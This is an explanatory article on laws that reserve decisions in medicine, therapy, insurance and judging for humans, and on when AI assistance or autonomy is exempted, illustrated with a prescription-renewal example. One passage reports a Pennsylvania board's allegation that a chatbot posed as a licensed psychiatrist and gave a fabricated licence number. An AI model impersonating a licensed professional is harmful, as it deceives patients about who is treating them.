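# Rules that require human experts to decide without AI, and exemptions from them

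## What a human-only decision rule is

A human-only rule is a legal or professional rule that requires a qualified person to reach a decision without a recommendation from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Final-decision rules are less strict and far more common. They let the expert see AI advice but require the expert to make or approve the decision. Many older laws do not mention AI, but only a person can comply with them, usually because they require a professional licence. Legislatures, licensing boards and courts have written rules of these kinds for medicine, psychotherapy, health insurance and judging. An exemption permits someone to depart from one of these rules. Whether to grant exemptions has become a practical question because AI systems now do some of the work reserved for people, including parts of prescription renewal.

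### One renewal under five arrangements

A pharmacist can refill a prescription that still has supplies left on it. A renewal generally needs authorisation from a licensed prescriber, which a pharmacist typically cannot give (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*).

Suppose a patient who has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for two years asks for another six months' supply. Someone has to check whether the patient has new symptoms or has started a medicine that interacts with the tablet, and whether recent blood tests look normal. The answer is usually to renew the prescription, but Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that a worrying laboratory value might lead a clinician to adjust or stop a medicine.

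In the simplest case, the doctor reads the record, questions the patient and decides unaided. Software may have stored the record, but no AI system recommends a decision.

A doctor can also decide after seeing AI advice, such as a drug interaction warning, a risk score or a suggestion to renew at the same dose. The doctor still works through the case and may disagree.

In another arrangement, the AI proposes a decision and the doctor approves it. For a prescription renewal, the system questions the patient, checks the record and drafts the renewal, which a doctor must sign before it goes to the pharmacy. A doctor who only gets advice from an AI still starts with the patient, but here the doctor starts with a finished draft and, when busy, may spend only a few seconds on it.

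If the AI acts and doctors check afterwards, the renewal goes straight to the pharmacy, and doctors later read all of the day's cases or a sample. They can correct a mistake, though the patient may already have taken some of the tablets. If the AI acts alone, no doctor reviews a renewal unless the system refers it to one or the patient complains.

The rules treat these arrangements very differently.

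| Arrangement | Human-only rule | Final-decision rule | Right to human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor decides unaided | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Doctor decides after seeing AI advice | Forbids | Allows | Allows |
| AI proposes, doctor approves | Forbids | Allows, if the approval is a real decision | Allows |
| AI acts, doctors check afterwards | Forbids | Forbids | Allows, if the patient can have a person reconsider |
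| AI acts alone | Forbids | Forbids | Allows, if the patient can have a person reconsider |

*The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns companies that human review may give them little protection if it is nominal, comes late or cannot change the recommendation. A signature meets the wording of many final-decision rules, but regulators increasingly want evidence that the signer exercised judgement.

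A right to human review, by contrast, belongs to the person affected by the decision, who may choose whether to use it, and it applies only after a machine has decided. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation grants this right for significant decisions made solely by automated means. Colorado's 2024 AI statute, according to Holland & Knight's *State AI Health Tracker* (2026), would have given people a right to appeal consequential AI decisions, including those of health insurers, but the legislature replaced it in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect. If the system refuses to renew a blood-pressure patient's prescription, the patient can object, but a patient whose tablets the system should have stopped has no reason to complain until harm appears.

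Some laws instead let people opt out of AI before a decision is made. *The history of state preemption and medical device regulation* finds that many state laws on "high risk" AI, passed or proposed, would require hospitals and doctors to let each patient decline an AI tool. One patient could then see a doctor who works without AI while another gets an automated prescription renewal.

A rule can also require a human decision for only one outcome. Washington State's 2026 law on prior authorisation, the process by which an insurer agrees in advance to pay for treatment, lets software approve a request, but only a licensed physician or other qualified professional can make the final decision to refuse it. That makes sense where lawmakers mainly fear wrongful refusals. It would work badly for prescribing, where a wrongful approval can injure the patient.

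Some products don't fit a single row of the table. In June 2026 the company UpDoc announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared its AI system, which talks to patients between appointments and adjusts their doses within limits their clinician has set. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) calls it the first patient-facing product built on a large language model to be cleared as a medical device. Whether it satisfies a final-decision rule depends on whether setting the limits counts as making the decision.

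### Why the law reserves expert work

Regulated expert work is work that the law reserves for licensed or appointed people, such as doctors, therapists and judges. The usual justification is that clients cannot judge the quality of what they receive. A patient rarely knows whether a prescription is sound before taking the medicine, and often cannot tell afterwards, because people recover or worsen for many other reasons. Some mistakes are also irreversible. The state therefore checks providers before they practise and can punish them afterwards.

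Licensing is the check made before someone may practise. In California, only a natural person (a human being, not a company or a machine) with a licence in good standing may practise medicine, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). An AI system may not diagnose, treat or present itself as a physician.

A licence permits only certain acts, which lawyers call the scope of practice. The pharmacist in the renewal example is a licensed expert on medicines but still cannot authorise the renewal. AI rules often follow the same professional boundaries, with odd results. The Illinois therapy law of 2025 covers psychologists but not physicians. *Governing AI for Mental Health* notes that a psychologist and a psychiatrist could therefore see the same patient, and only the psychologist would face the added liability for using an AI tool.

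Discipline comes after the decision. Doctors must meet a standard of care, which the Medical Board of California describes as the skill, knowledge and care that other reasonably careful physicians would ordinarily exercise in similar circumstances at the time. California law also requires an appropriate examination and a medical reason before a doctor prescribes. A doctor who falls short may lose their licence and may face a malpractice suit from the patient. Judges are appointed or elected, and published reasons and appeals are the main check on their work, but they too are named people who answer for their decisions.

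These rules were not written with AI in mind, but they still constrain it. They create an implicit human requirement, which is a rule that doesn't mention AI but that only a person can satisfy. The Medical Board of California notes that the state's Medical Practice Act does not stop physicians from using AI as a tool, and does not require a live conversation with the patient where the standard of care permits remote treatment. A California doctor may therefore take AI advice on a renewal, or approve an AI draft after proper review. But letting the AI issue the renewal itself would conflict with the licensing law, whatever the state's AI statutes provide.

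Pennsylvania is testing how far such rules reach. In May 2026 its State Board of Medicine filed a complaint against Character Technologies, alleging that one of the company's chatbots claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist, gave a fabricated licence number and offered to conduct psychiatric assessments. Holland & Knight describes it as the first action in which a state medical board has accused an AI chatbot of practising medicine without authorisation. The company says its characters are fictional entertainment. Manatt Health says that because the state is seeking an injunction under its Medical Practice Act, it need not wait for proof that a patient was harmed. No court has ruled against the company.

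Insurance law also contains many rules that implicitly require a human to decide. A 2017 Arkansas law requires a licensed physician to make any decision to refuse prior authorisation, and Holland & Knight's tracker lists comparable provisions in Kentucky, Michigan, Oklahoma and elsewhere. The drafters had clerks and nurses in mind, but these laws also prevent insurers in those states from refusing authorisation based on AI alone.

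### Assisted and autonomous exemptions

An assisted exemption lets the expert use AI recommendations where the rule would otherwise forbid them. For the blood-pressure patient, the doctor could read the AI's advice or approve its draft. An autonomous exemption lets the AI decide some cases with no person deciding first, so the patient's renewal could go out before any doctor had seen it, or without one ever seeing it.

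An assisted exemption is needed only under a human-only rule, because a final-decision rule already lets the doctor take advice from AI. An autonomous exemption has to override any final-decision rule and usually the licensing law as well, so a company might need one even in a state that has never passed an AI statute.

The evidence should differ accordingly. An assisted exemption depends on whether doctors who see the AI's advice decide better than doctors who do not, and the AI's accuracy alone cannot show that. The Medical Board of California quotes the legislator who wrote a California bill on AI in health care, who cites a 2023 study. In that study, carefully designed AI slightly improved clinicians' diagnostic accuracy for certain disorders, while advice from a systematically biased model lowered it from 73% to 62%. The legislator concluded that a human in the loop is "not a panacea".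 The result also gives some support to assisted use, because the same clinicians did better or worse depending on the quality of the advice. Even an AI system somewhat less accurate than the average doctor might qualify for an assisted exemption if it catches mistakes that doctors miss and doctors can recognise when to ignore it.

For an autonomous exemption, the main evidence becomes the AI's own record on the cases it would actually receive. The comparator (the person, team or procedure the system is measured against) might be a doctor deciding the same cases or the care patients get today. For some patients, that care involves a long wait. Tanner reports that patients may struggle to see a clinician just to renew a medicine, particularly where providers are scarce. Average performance is not enough, because a system could handle 99 routine renewals perfectly and miss the one patient whose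 kidneys are failing, which is the kind of case the requirement for a doctor was meant to catch. The evidence therefore also has to show how reliably the system hands such patients to a person. Utah has let several companies test AI prescribing, and in one pilot, reductions in doctors' review depend on both 95% agreement with the reviewing doctors and a record of no missed "hard stops".

Critics of assisted use worry mainly about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence points elsewhere. They also object to the position assisted use puts the expert in. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* notes that under the European Union's AI Act, hospitals must assign oversight of high-risk AI to a competent person, and that the clinician given this task is accountable for a system that neither the clinician nor, often, the hospital can verify.

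A more basic objection to autonomous use is that nobody qualified has considered the patient. Utah's Medical Licensing Board raised this in April 2026 when it asked the state to suspend an AI renewal pilot, arguing that renewals require clinical reassessment. Boards also can't discipline an AI system as they would a doctor, because it has no licence to suspend. Holland & Knight stress that Utah's agreements with companies neither license the AI nor shield anyone from malpractice claims. Automation bias still affects autonomous schemes, through the doctors who check a sample of decisions afterwards.

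### How common each kind of rule is

Strict human-only rules are rare. The clearest example is the policy that the High Court of Kerala, in India, issued for its district courts in July 2025. According to Telangana Today, it bars the use of AI tools to reach findings, reliefs, orders or judgments "under any circumstances", because responsibility for a judgment lies fully with the judge. The policy allows approved AI tools for other tasks, but courts must log each use and the human check that followed. Some Indian judges had already experimented with AI. SpicyIP's *Bench and Bot* (2025) mentions the controversy after the Punjab and Haryana High Court used ChatGPT in deciding a bail plea.

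A 2025 Texas law on health insurance comes close to a human-only decision rule. According to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025), it prohibits the agents who review treatment requests for insurers from using an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly", though they may use one for administrative support and fraud detection. The words "or partly" make the law much stricter than the usual American rule, but it covers only refusals.

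Final-decision rules are common and vary in strictness. Another Texas law of 2025 lets practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment if they tell patients and review the records it creates. Illinois lets therapists adopt AI-drafted treatment plans after review and approval, but bars them from using AI to detect clients' emotions. The typical insurance rule is looser still, since an insurer can comply while relying heavily on the software. Epstein Becker Green (2026), a law firm that tracks state AI laws, reports that the main health legislation of 2026 strengthened or clarified bans on using AI as the *sole* basis for refusing coverage and required a human to review the result.

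By about the end of July 2026, legislators in 27 US states had introduced 46 bills that year on the use of AI in clinical care, and six states had enacted seven of them, according to Manatt Health. California has since enacted at least one more. Across all health uses of AI, including insurance and chatbots, the 2026 total by about the end of July was 33 laws in 22 states. Manatt's *2025 AI Policy and Health Care Priorities In Review* lists 34 laws in 21 states for the whole of 2025.

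Three of the seven clinical-care laws govern who decides, and all three deal with mental health. Colorado's and Maine's forbid AI to make independent therapeutic decisions and require a professional to review any treatment plan it generates. Vermont's allows AI tools if a mental health professional reviews and approves the services. Most of the others concern notice and consent when AI records a session, or human review of billing claims. So for the blood-pressure patient in most states, ordinary medical licensing law still keeps a doctor in charge of the renewal.

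## How the rules are worded

Two rules can both require a person to decide, yet one can allow an AI tool that the other prohibits. The difference is usually in a few phrases, which determine whether someone needs an exemption and which part of the rule it would have to lift.

### The parts of a rule

Most of these rules have six parts, although drafters rarely label them.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
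|---|---|---|
| Reserved decision | Which decision a person must make | Refusing prior authorisation (Washington State) |
| Forbidden AI contribution | How much AI may contribute to that decision | Nothing at all towards a refusal (Texas insurers) |
| Duty holder | Who breaks the law if AI contributes too much | The therapist who uses the tool (Illinois) |
| Permitted uses | What AI may still do around the decision | Scheduling, billing and record-keeping (Nevada therapists) |
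| Penalty | What follows a breach | A fine of up to $10,000 per violation (Illinois) |
| Exceptions | Whom or what the rule leaves out | Religious counselling (Illinois) |

The rules differ most in how much AI involvement they forbid. For example, when a patient wants another six months of blood-pressure tablets, a ban on decisions that rest solely on AI lets the doctor sign a renewal that an AI system drafted. A ban on letting AI decide independently has much the same effect. If the law instead forbids AI to replace professional judgement, lawyers could disagree about whether a doctor breaks it by signing such drafts all afternoon without opening a record. Under a ban on decisions that rest even partly on AI, the doctor could not consult an AI risk score.

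The permitted uses can matter as much. Some rules only give examples of what AI may do. Others give a closed list, which forbids everything else, including kinds of tool that did not exist when the legislature voted.

### The Illinois therapy law

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, Public Act 104-0054, on 1 August 2025, and it took effect immediately. Both chambers of the General Assembly had passed it unanimously, according to *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), an announcement by the Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, which enforces the Act. The announcement mentions protecting therapists' jobs as well as patients. Section 5 of the Act gives only patient protection as its purpose. It aims to ensure that people who seek therapy get it from qualified professionals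 rather than from unlicensed providers, "including unregulated artificial intelligence systems".

Section 10 defines therapy as any service that diagnoses, treats or improves a person's mental or behavioural health. Its definition of "licensed professional" covers psychologists, social workers, counsellors, marriage and family therapists, some addiction counsellors, music therapists and advanced psychiatric nurses. It also covers anyone else the state authorises to provide therapy, "except for a physician".

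The exclusion of physicians fits badly with section 20(a), which forbids any individual or company to provide, advertise or offer therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it. Taken literally, that would stop psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this, since the provision is clearly aimed at companies that offer a chatbot as a therapist.

Section 15 allows a licensed professional to use AI for administrative and supplementary support. Administrative support includes scheduling, billing and general messages about appointments. Supplementary support covers tasks that help the professional deliver therapy but do not involve therapeutic communication, such as keeping records and therapy notes, finding outside services for a client, and analysing anonymised data for trends, subject to the professional's review. The professional keeps full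 responsibility for everything the system produces.

Before anyone records or transcribes a session, the client must receive written notice that AI will be used and for what purpose, and must agree in writing. Accepting general terms of use does not count, and the client can withdraw consent later. Section 15 does not require consent when a therapist gives the AI typed notes.

Section 20(b) begins by confining professionals to the uses that section 15 permits. It then names four things that they may not let AI do:

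- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication;
- generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans without the professional's review and approval;
- detect emotions or mental states.

These bans differ in strictness. The rules on decisions and treatment plans are final-decision rules, because AI may contribute if the professional stays in charge. The bans on therapeutic communication and on detecting emotions apply even if a professional reviews the AI's output. For example, if a program analyses a client's voice and warns that the client sounds increasingly desperate, the therapist may not use the warning, even as one sign among many, without an assisted exemption.

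Under Section 30, the department can fine individuals and companies up to $10,000 for each violation. It sets the amount after a hearing, according to the harm done and the circumstances. Section 35 exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that are open to the public and do not claim to offer therapy. Representative Bob Morgan, who backed the bill, said in the department's announcement that people would still have access to relaxation and calming apps.

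The Act has no waiver procedure. The department may investigate and fine, but no section allows it to suspend a requirement so that a tool can be tried, however good the evidence for the tool. A company could get permission only under another law or through an amendment to the Act.

### Testing the Illinois Act on a treatment plan

Suppose a psychologist in Chicago has seen a client eight times for panic attacks. The psychologist gives typed session notes to an AI tool, which drafts a treatment plan with twelve weekly sessions and exercises in which the client gradually faces the situations that trigger the attacks. The psychologist reads the draft, removes two exercises that seem premature and approves the rest.

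Section 20(b) bars AI from generating treatment plans without the professional's review and approval, so it seems to allow plans that get both. But the same section limits AI to the uses in section 15, and neither of that section's lists includes treatment plans.

Under a strict interpretation, the psychologist has broken the law, because a treatment plan is the substance of therapy and drafting one is more than support. The words about review are part of a prohibition, and conduct that falls outside that prohibition is not automatically allowed if section 15 does not permit it. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), the licensing board's comparison of other states' laws for its members, leans toward this interpretation. It summarizes the Illinois Act as allowing AI to provide only administrative or supplementary support.

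The lenient interpretation relies on the definition of supplementary support, whose examples are expressly not exhaustive. A task qualifies if it assists the professional, is not administrative and involves no therapeutic communication. Therapeutic communication includes working *with the client* on a treatment plan, but a tool that drafts from notes has no contact with the client. The strict interpretation also makes the words about review pointless, because AI could not draft a plan whether or not anyone reviewed it. Courts usually avoid interpretations that have this effect on part of a statute. The National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* takes the lenient view and groups Illinois with Colorado and Maine, where AI may draft plans that a clinician reviews and approves.

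The lenient view is stronger, but it protects the psychologist only on these exact facts. If the tool went through the draft with the client and adjusted it to the client's replies, it would be engaging in therapeutic communication, and the psychologist's later approval would not make that permissible. If the tool worked from a recording, the psychologist would need the client's written consent.

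The Act is less clear about diagnosis by AI, because it does not define "mental states". A tool that concludes from the notes that the client has panic disorder, or feels hopeless, may have detected one. A cautious psychologist would make the diagnosis themselves and ask the AI only for a plan based on it.

In Nevada, the same AI-drafted plan would be unlawful even with careful review, because the state generally limits therapists to using AI for administrative tasks. Rhode Island, with limited exceptions, forbids therapists to use AI to "determine" recommendations or treatment plans. It is debatable whether a tool determines a plan when a therapist edits and approves its draft.

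### California's AB 1979

The first version of California's AB 1979 was close to a human-only rule for all clinical work, but the signed version imposes a duty to make reasonable efforts. Assembly member Mia Bonta wrote the bill, and the California Nurses Association sponsored it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces the signed text and the official summary of each draft. The third column of the table applies each version to a doctor who approves an AI-drafted prescription renewal.

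| Version | Central requirement on clinics and hospitals | AI drafts a renewal, doctor approves it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Use no AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgement | Unlawful |
| Early April | Use no AI to replace that judgement | Arguable |
| Late April | Ensure that no clinical decision rests solely on AI output, and that a professional exercises independent judgement when approving one | Lawful if the doctor really judges |
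| July and final | Take reasonable steps to ensure that the professional keeps the ability to exercise independent judgement | Lawful if the clinic leaves the doctor free to judge |

The nurses wanted the March draft's broad scope. A fact sheet from the union National Nurses United lists patient assessment, diagnosis, clinical documentation and patient hand-offs among the activities from which the bill would have barred AI. According to the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), the nurses' association rejected the "human in the loop" model, in which the AI does the substantive work and the clinician signs off. It asked instead for a "human in command", a professional who makes the decision.

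Doctors, hospitals and technology companies answered that the ban would cover tools that clinicians already used and supervised. The California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), a letter of 26 March, gives examples such as early warnings of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), alerts about worrying laboratory results, draft discharge instructions and summaries for shift changes. The California Medical Association made a similar argument for doctors. TechNet, which represents technology companies, objected that the bill did not distinguish low-risk uses, such as patient reminders, from high-risk ones.

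The health committee suggested the softer word "replace" and passed the bill by 12 votes to 3. Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026) reworded the ban again to require facilities to ensure that no clinical decision was "based solely" on an AI system's output. The resulting draft, which the Medical Board of California summarised in May, also required clinics to ensure that a professional exercised independent judgement when approving a decision based on AI output.

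In *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, a notice that the hospital association sent to Assembly members on 19 May, Farouk (2026) still objected that the definition of a clinical decision was so broad that the word "solely" hardly narrowed the bill. That goes too far, because a nurse who examines a patient after a sepsis alert does not rely solely on the alert.

Farouk's objection to the word "ensure" was stronger. The duty fell on the hospital, but only the clinician can exercise judgement, and a hospital cannot tell from a signature how much thought the clinician gave the decision. Farouk added that state rules on sharing patient records in practice require software that sorts and ranks information for clinicians. Hospitals would have had to prove that clinicians did not rely solely on that software.

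Later amendments met most of these objections. One required the professional to *retain the ability* to exercise independent judgement, rather than to *exercise* it. By July the legislature had also deleted the clause about decisions based solely on AI and changed "ensure" to "take reasonable steps to ensure". The final text narrowed the definition of a clinical decision support system, the kind of tool that triggers the duty, to exclude appointment management, payment processing and patient education, so long as the task does not require a licence.

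The California Hospital Association ended up neutral on the bill, according to its *Bill Tracker*. So did the California Medical Association, according to *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, a Chinese-language World Journal report on the new law.

### What "reasonable steps" requires

The signed law does not define "reasonable steps", and it makes the clinic responsible more for whether doctors can exercise independent judgement than for whether they do. Suppose a clinic gives its doctors the full record beside each AI-drafted renewal, enough time to read it and an easy way to refuse, but one doctor approves a draft after three seconds without reading anything. The clinic has probably complied with the signed law, because the doctor was able to exercise independent judgement. It would have breached the late-April draft, because nobody exercised that judgement. A clinic that expected 200 approvals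 an hour, or punished doctors who rejected drafts, would risk breaching either version.

Commentary on the law tends to overstate this duty. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) says clinics must take reasonable steps to ensure that a provider *exercises* independent judgement, under a heading that gives the clinician the final call. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), by another law firm, is closer to the statute and describes a duty to preserve the provider's ability to exercise that judgement.

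A separate subsection makes the law a final-decision rule. It bars health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices from letting AI "independently perform" any clinical function that the law requires a licensed person to perform, and from using AI to direct unlicensed staff in such a function. For example, a clinic could not have an AI system tell a medical assistant how to change a patient's dose without a doctor's involvement. Trainees working towards a licence may use AI tools in supervised courses.

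AB 1979 relies on other California laws to determine which functions need a licence, so its ban will widen or narrow as those laws change. For example, if the legislature let an AI system renew blood-pressure prescriptions, that function would no longer be reserved for a licensed person and the ban would stop covering it.

The legislature softened enforcement too. The March draft treated a breach as unfair competition and exposed hospitals and clinics to the penalties in their own licensing laws. The final section sets no fine. It places the main duty on institutions, but the only people it expressly subjects to board discipline are doctors, who answer to the medical boards. If a breach amounts to unlicensed practice, the relevant licensing board can seek a court order to stop it. Boards and agencies also keep any other powers they have.

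The law may change little at first. World Journal reports that neither Bonta's spokesman nor the nurses' association could name a current use of AI that the law would stop. An early test could come from Kaiser Permanente, a large health provider. The National Union of Healthcare Workers complained to regulators in July 2026 that a Kaiser algorithm recommended levels of mental health care without supervision by a licensed clinician. Kaiser says that clinicians, not technology, make its care decisions. If the union's account is right, the outcome will depend on whether the law reserves recommending a level of care for licensed people.

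### Two bills the governor vetoed

Newsom vetoed two related bills on the day he signed AB 1979. The first, SB 903, began in much the same form as the Illinois Act and had the same title. The April draft flatly banned letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or judge how urgent a person's symptoms were, according to the Board of Behavioral Sciences' analysis. By September the bill was more permissive than the Illinois Act. It would have let AI make therapeutic decisions and detect emotions if a licensed professional reviewed and approved the result, according to CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026).

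SB 903 passed its final votes 40 to 0 in the California Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026). Newsom vetoed it, concluding that its definitions were broad enough to harm legitimate clinical tools. According to the National Law Review, in his veto message he objected in particular to "requiring routine screening determinations to receive direct approval".

That objection concerns volume. A clinic that screened 500 people a week with an AI questionnaire would have needed a professional to approve all 500 results, including those of people who plainly needed an ordinary appointment. TechNet's California director, Robert Boykin, had made the same argument in Jefferson Public Radio's *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026), saying that every county in the state was short of behavioural health workers and that the bill put a "clinician bottleneck" in front of tools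 that help patients reach care faster. The professional associations behind the bill argued that chatbots can mishandle a crisis. An automated screen that wrongly rates a suicidal person as routine would do the harm they feared. Requiring a professional to approve only the low-urgency results might have met much of both concerns.

SB 903 was also unusually careful about who bears the duty. In the April draft, therapists who chose an AI tool themselves were responsible for using it lawfully. If an employer required or authorised the tool, the employer was responsible for its compliance and the therapist only for using it in a clinically appropriate way. The Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists, pointed out that it was unclear who would act against an employer, or which of several boards would handle a chatbot that provided therapy without claiming to belong to any particular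 profession. The board had by then received a few complaints about AI in therapy, including one about a therapist who used AI to guide conversations during a session.

The second bill, AB 2575, would have protected the human judgement that AB 1979 depends on by barring employers from retaliating against health workers for overriding an AI system's output or for following it. An amended version, summarised by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), covered only retaliation "based solely on" the worker's choice. According to Holland & Knight, Newsom called that standard impractical and said that the state's labour commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. Employers can nearly always cite another reason for a dismissal, so a worker would have struggled to prove that the override was the only one.

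AB 2575 would also have changed who is liable for mistakes. If an AI system recommends a dangerous dose, a nurse fails to override it and the patient sues, the system's developer can argue that the nurse's failure was a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the legal link between the developer's error and the injury. According to CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026), the bill would have denied that defence to anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system. Without that provision, a final-decision rule can help a developer, because it makes a clinician responsible for catching the developer's errors.

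Newsom praised the aims of both bills and invited the legislature to try again. Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote SB 903, has promised to reintroduce it in the session that opens on 7 December 2026.

### Rules that cover only one outcome

SB 1120, a California law of 2024, bars health insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care on the grounds that it is not medically necessary, but does not bar it from approving care. Any AI that an insurer uses to review requests must also work from the patient's own history and circumstances and, according to the Assembly Committee on Health's summary, must "not supplant health care provider decision making".

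A further sentence reserves determinations of medical necessity for a licensed physician or another competent professional. BenefitsPRO's *California governor vetoes PBM bill and private equity deal review bill* (2024) took this to cover all such decisions, including approvals. A narrower reading, under which software may still approve requests, fits the statute better. The sentence refers to an older provision on who may deny or modify a request, and the words "deny, delay, or modify" would add little if software could not approve requests either.

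If a doctor requests twelve sessions of physiotherapy for a patient after a knee operation, the insurer's software may approve all twelve. It may not refuse the request or modify it, for example by offering six. An insurer that automates only approvals therefore needs no exemption.

California's law, SB 1120, is also looser than the Texas ban on refusals made "wholly or partly" by software. It bars software from refusing care based "in whole or in part" on medical necessity, but those words do not limit how much software may contribute to a professional's decision, so a Californian insurer's software may recommend a refusal to the doctor who makes it. The National Law Review lists Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Indiana, Iowa and Nebraska among other states that keep clinicians involved in health plans' decisions. Members of Congress introduced two similar federal bills in the summer of 2026.

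### Rules that require a person without mentioning AI

A rule that implicitly requires a human can block automation that its drafters did not have in mind. Britain's Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, which protect patients from unnecessary X-rays and CT scans, are an example. They divide responsibility among a referrer, who requests the scan; a practitioner, who must judge that its expected benefit outweighs the radiation risk; and an operator, who carries out the practical work.

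According to *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a consultation by the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, an identifiable, registered health professional must fill each of the three roles. The requirement also covers interpreting the scan and reporting the result. An AI system cannot hold a role because it cannot register with a professional body or answer to a court. The regulations as made in 2017 are slightly looser about the operator, who may be any person entitled to do the work under the employer's procedures, but this still excludes software.

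An AI system may mark a shadow on a chest X-ray or draft a preliminary report, and the government says changes made in 2024 were meant to enable this kind of assistance. But a person must take responsibility for every report, even when the scan is plainly normal. A hospital that wanted AI to clear normal scans on its own would need an autonomous exemption, which the government has proposed to test in pilots.

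Prescribing laws reserve the prescription and the responsibility for it to physicians, but leave them fairly free in how they gather the information. The Medical Board of California notes, for example, that the state does not require a live conversation with the patient. An AI system could therefore question a blood-pressure patient in the evening and a physician could review the answers and the record the next morning, provided that careful physicians would accept this as an adequate examination.

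Rules that implicitly require a human usually leave more room for assisted use than rules written for AI. They contain no list of permitted tools, and the expert may take AI advice unless another rule forbids it. They are harder to adapt to autonomous use. The Illinois legislature could exempt a tool from the state's ban on using AI to detect emotions in therapy without changing anything else, because the therapist would remain responsible. If Parliament let software report X-rays on its own, it would also have to decide who took over the duties that the regulations now give to a person, such as the hospital, the manufacturer or a supervising radiologist.

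### Courts in France and Kerala

France's data protection act has contained a rule on court decisions since it was passed in 1978. Under that rule, now in article 47, no court decision that involves assessing a person's conduct may be based on automated processing of personal data meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. The article's next paragraph covers other decisions with significant effects and, like European data protection law, forbids only those based solely on automated processing, with exceptions. The court rule omits the word "solely" and has no exceptions, so a judge cannot cure a breach by citing an additional reason.

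The French rule is strict but narrow. It covers only the evaluation of personality, and only in one kind of judgment. It does not cover a program that estimates compensation for an injury from past awards, because the program does not evaluate anyone's personality. The article forbids a decision based on a personality score, but it does not clearly forbid a judge to see one. A judge who read a score and then gave wholly separate reasons could claim to have complied.

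The Kerala High Court's 2025 policy is much broader, barring AI from judgments whatever the subject of the case. It binds district judges and their staff, interns and law clerks. It allows approved tools for tasks such as legal research and translation, and a breach can lead to disciplinary action.

The two rules treat the same tools differently at a hearing where a judge must sentence a convicted person.

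| AI contribution | France, article 47 | Kerala policy |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the offender's personality or likely conduct | The sentence may not rest on it | Forbidden as a means of reaching the sentence |
| Draft of the sentence and reasons, with no personality assessment | Not covered | Forbidden |
| Search for earlier judgments | Not covered | Allowed with an approved tool and a human check |

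The Kerala policy is still unclear about research. A search tool that ranks earlier cases recommends nothing, but it can considerably influence the result by putting one precedent first. A court that wanted to test AI advice on sentencing would also face different obstacles in Kerala and France. The High Court wrote the Kerala policy and can amend it, but in France an experiment that based sentences on personality scores would need an act of parliament.

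## What counts as deciding without AI

A human-only rule is easy to follow when AI is a separate program that experts can leave closed, but harder when AI sorts their work, summarizes their files and answers their searches. Forbidding every trace of AI would rule out much of a hospital's ordinary software, while forbidding only explicit advice would still allow AI output that influences experts almost as strongly.

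One workable definition is that an expert decides without an AI recommendation if they record their decision before seeing any AI output that reveals which answer the system favours. The record must show any later change. For most outputs, the test is whether a stranger who saw nothing else could guess the favoured answer. The words "low risk" would reveal it, but a list of blood-pressure readings would not.

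### Where information turns into advice

Suppose an AI system summarizes a patient's 200-page record in one page before a doctor decides whether to renew the patient's blood-pressure tablets. Even if the page contains only facts and no recommendation, the system has chosen which facts to include. Its omissions are more dangerous than its mistakes, because the doctor can check a statement against the record but has no reason to look for a fainting spell that the summary leaves out. A sensible rule would allow summaries if each statement links to the original entry, but not verdicts such as "suitable for renewal". For a decision as serious as a prison sentence, the rule could reasonably require the judge to read the original documents.

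Software can also reorder an expert's work, for example by moving suspicious chest X-rays to the top of a radiologist's list. Radiologists soon learn what a place near the top means, so the order acts as a crude risk score. It also determines which patients wait longer. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, describes a more extreme version on social networks, where AI picks out posts that may break the rules, removes some and passes others to human moderators. The moderators have no say over the posts that never reach them. A sensible rule would allow reordering only if a person reads every case within a set time, so that no case can drop out of the queue.

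Some software draws boxes on a mammogram around only the tissue it rates as suspicious. Even without naming a diagnosis, a box shows the radiologist the software's assessment, and a scan without boxes reassures the radiologist. The radiologist may also search less carefully outside a box. A human-only rule should therefore keep boxes off the screen until the radiologist has finished reading the scan. The rule can still allow software that sharpens the whole image or measures a lump the radiologist has already found.

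Literature searches are harder to classify. Suppose a doctor looks up the possible causes of a patient's high blood pressure, pounding headaches and bouts of sweating. A traditional index returns articles, but a search tool with an AI-written answer may name phaeochromocytoma, a rare tumour usually found in the adrenal gland, as the likely cause, which the doctor might never have thought of. This is a recommendation if the doctor asked about this patient, but it is closer to reading a textbook if they asked what causes these symptoms in general. The two queries could use the same words. Forbidding such searches would make little sense, because the doctor still has to order the tests that confirm or exclude the tumour. A more sensible rule would forbid experts to enter a patient's details and ask for a conclusion, even though some general questions will come close to that.

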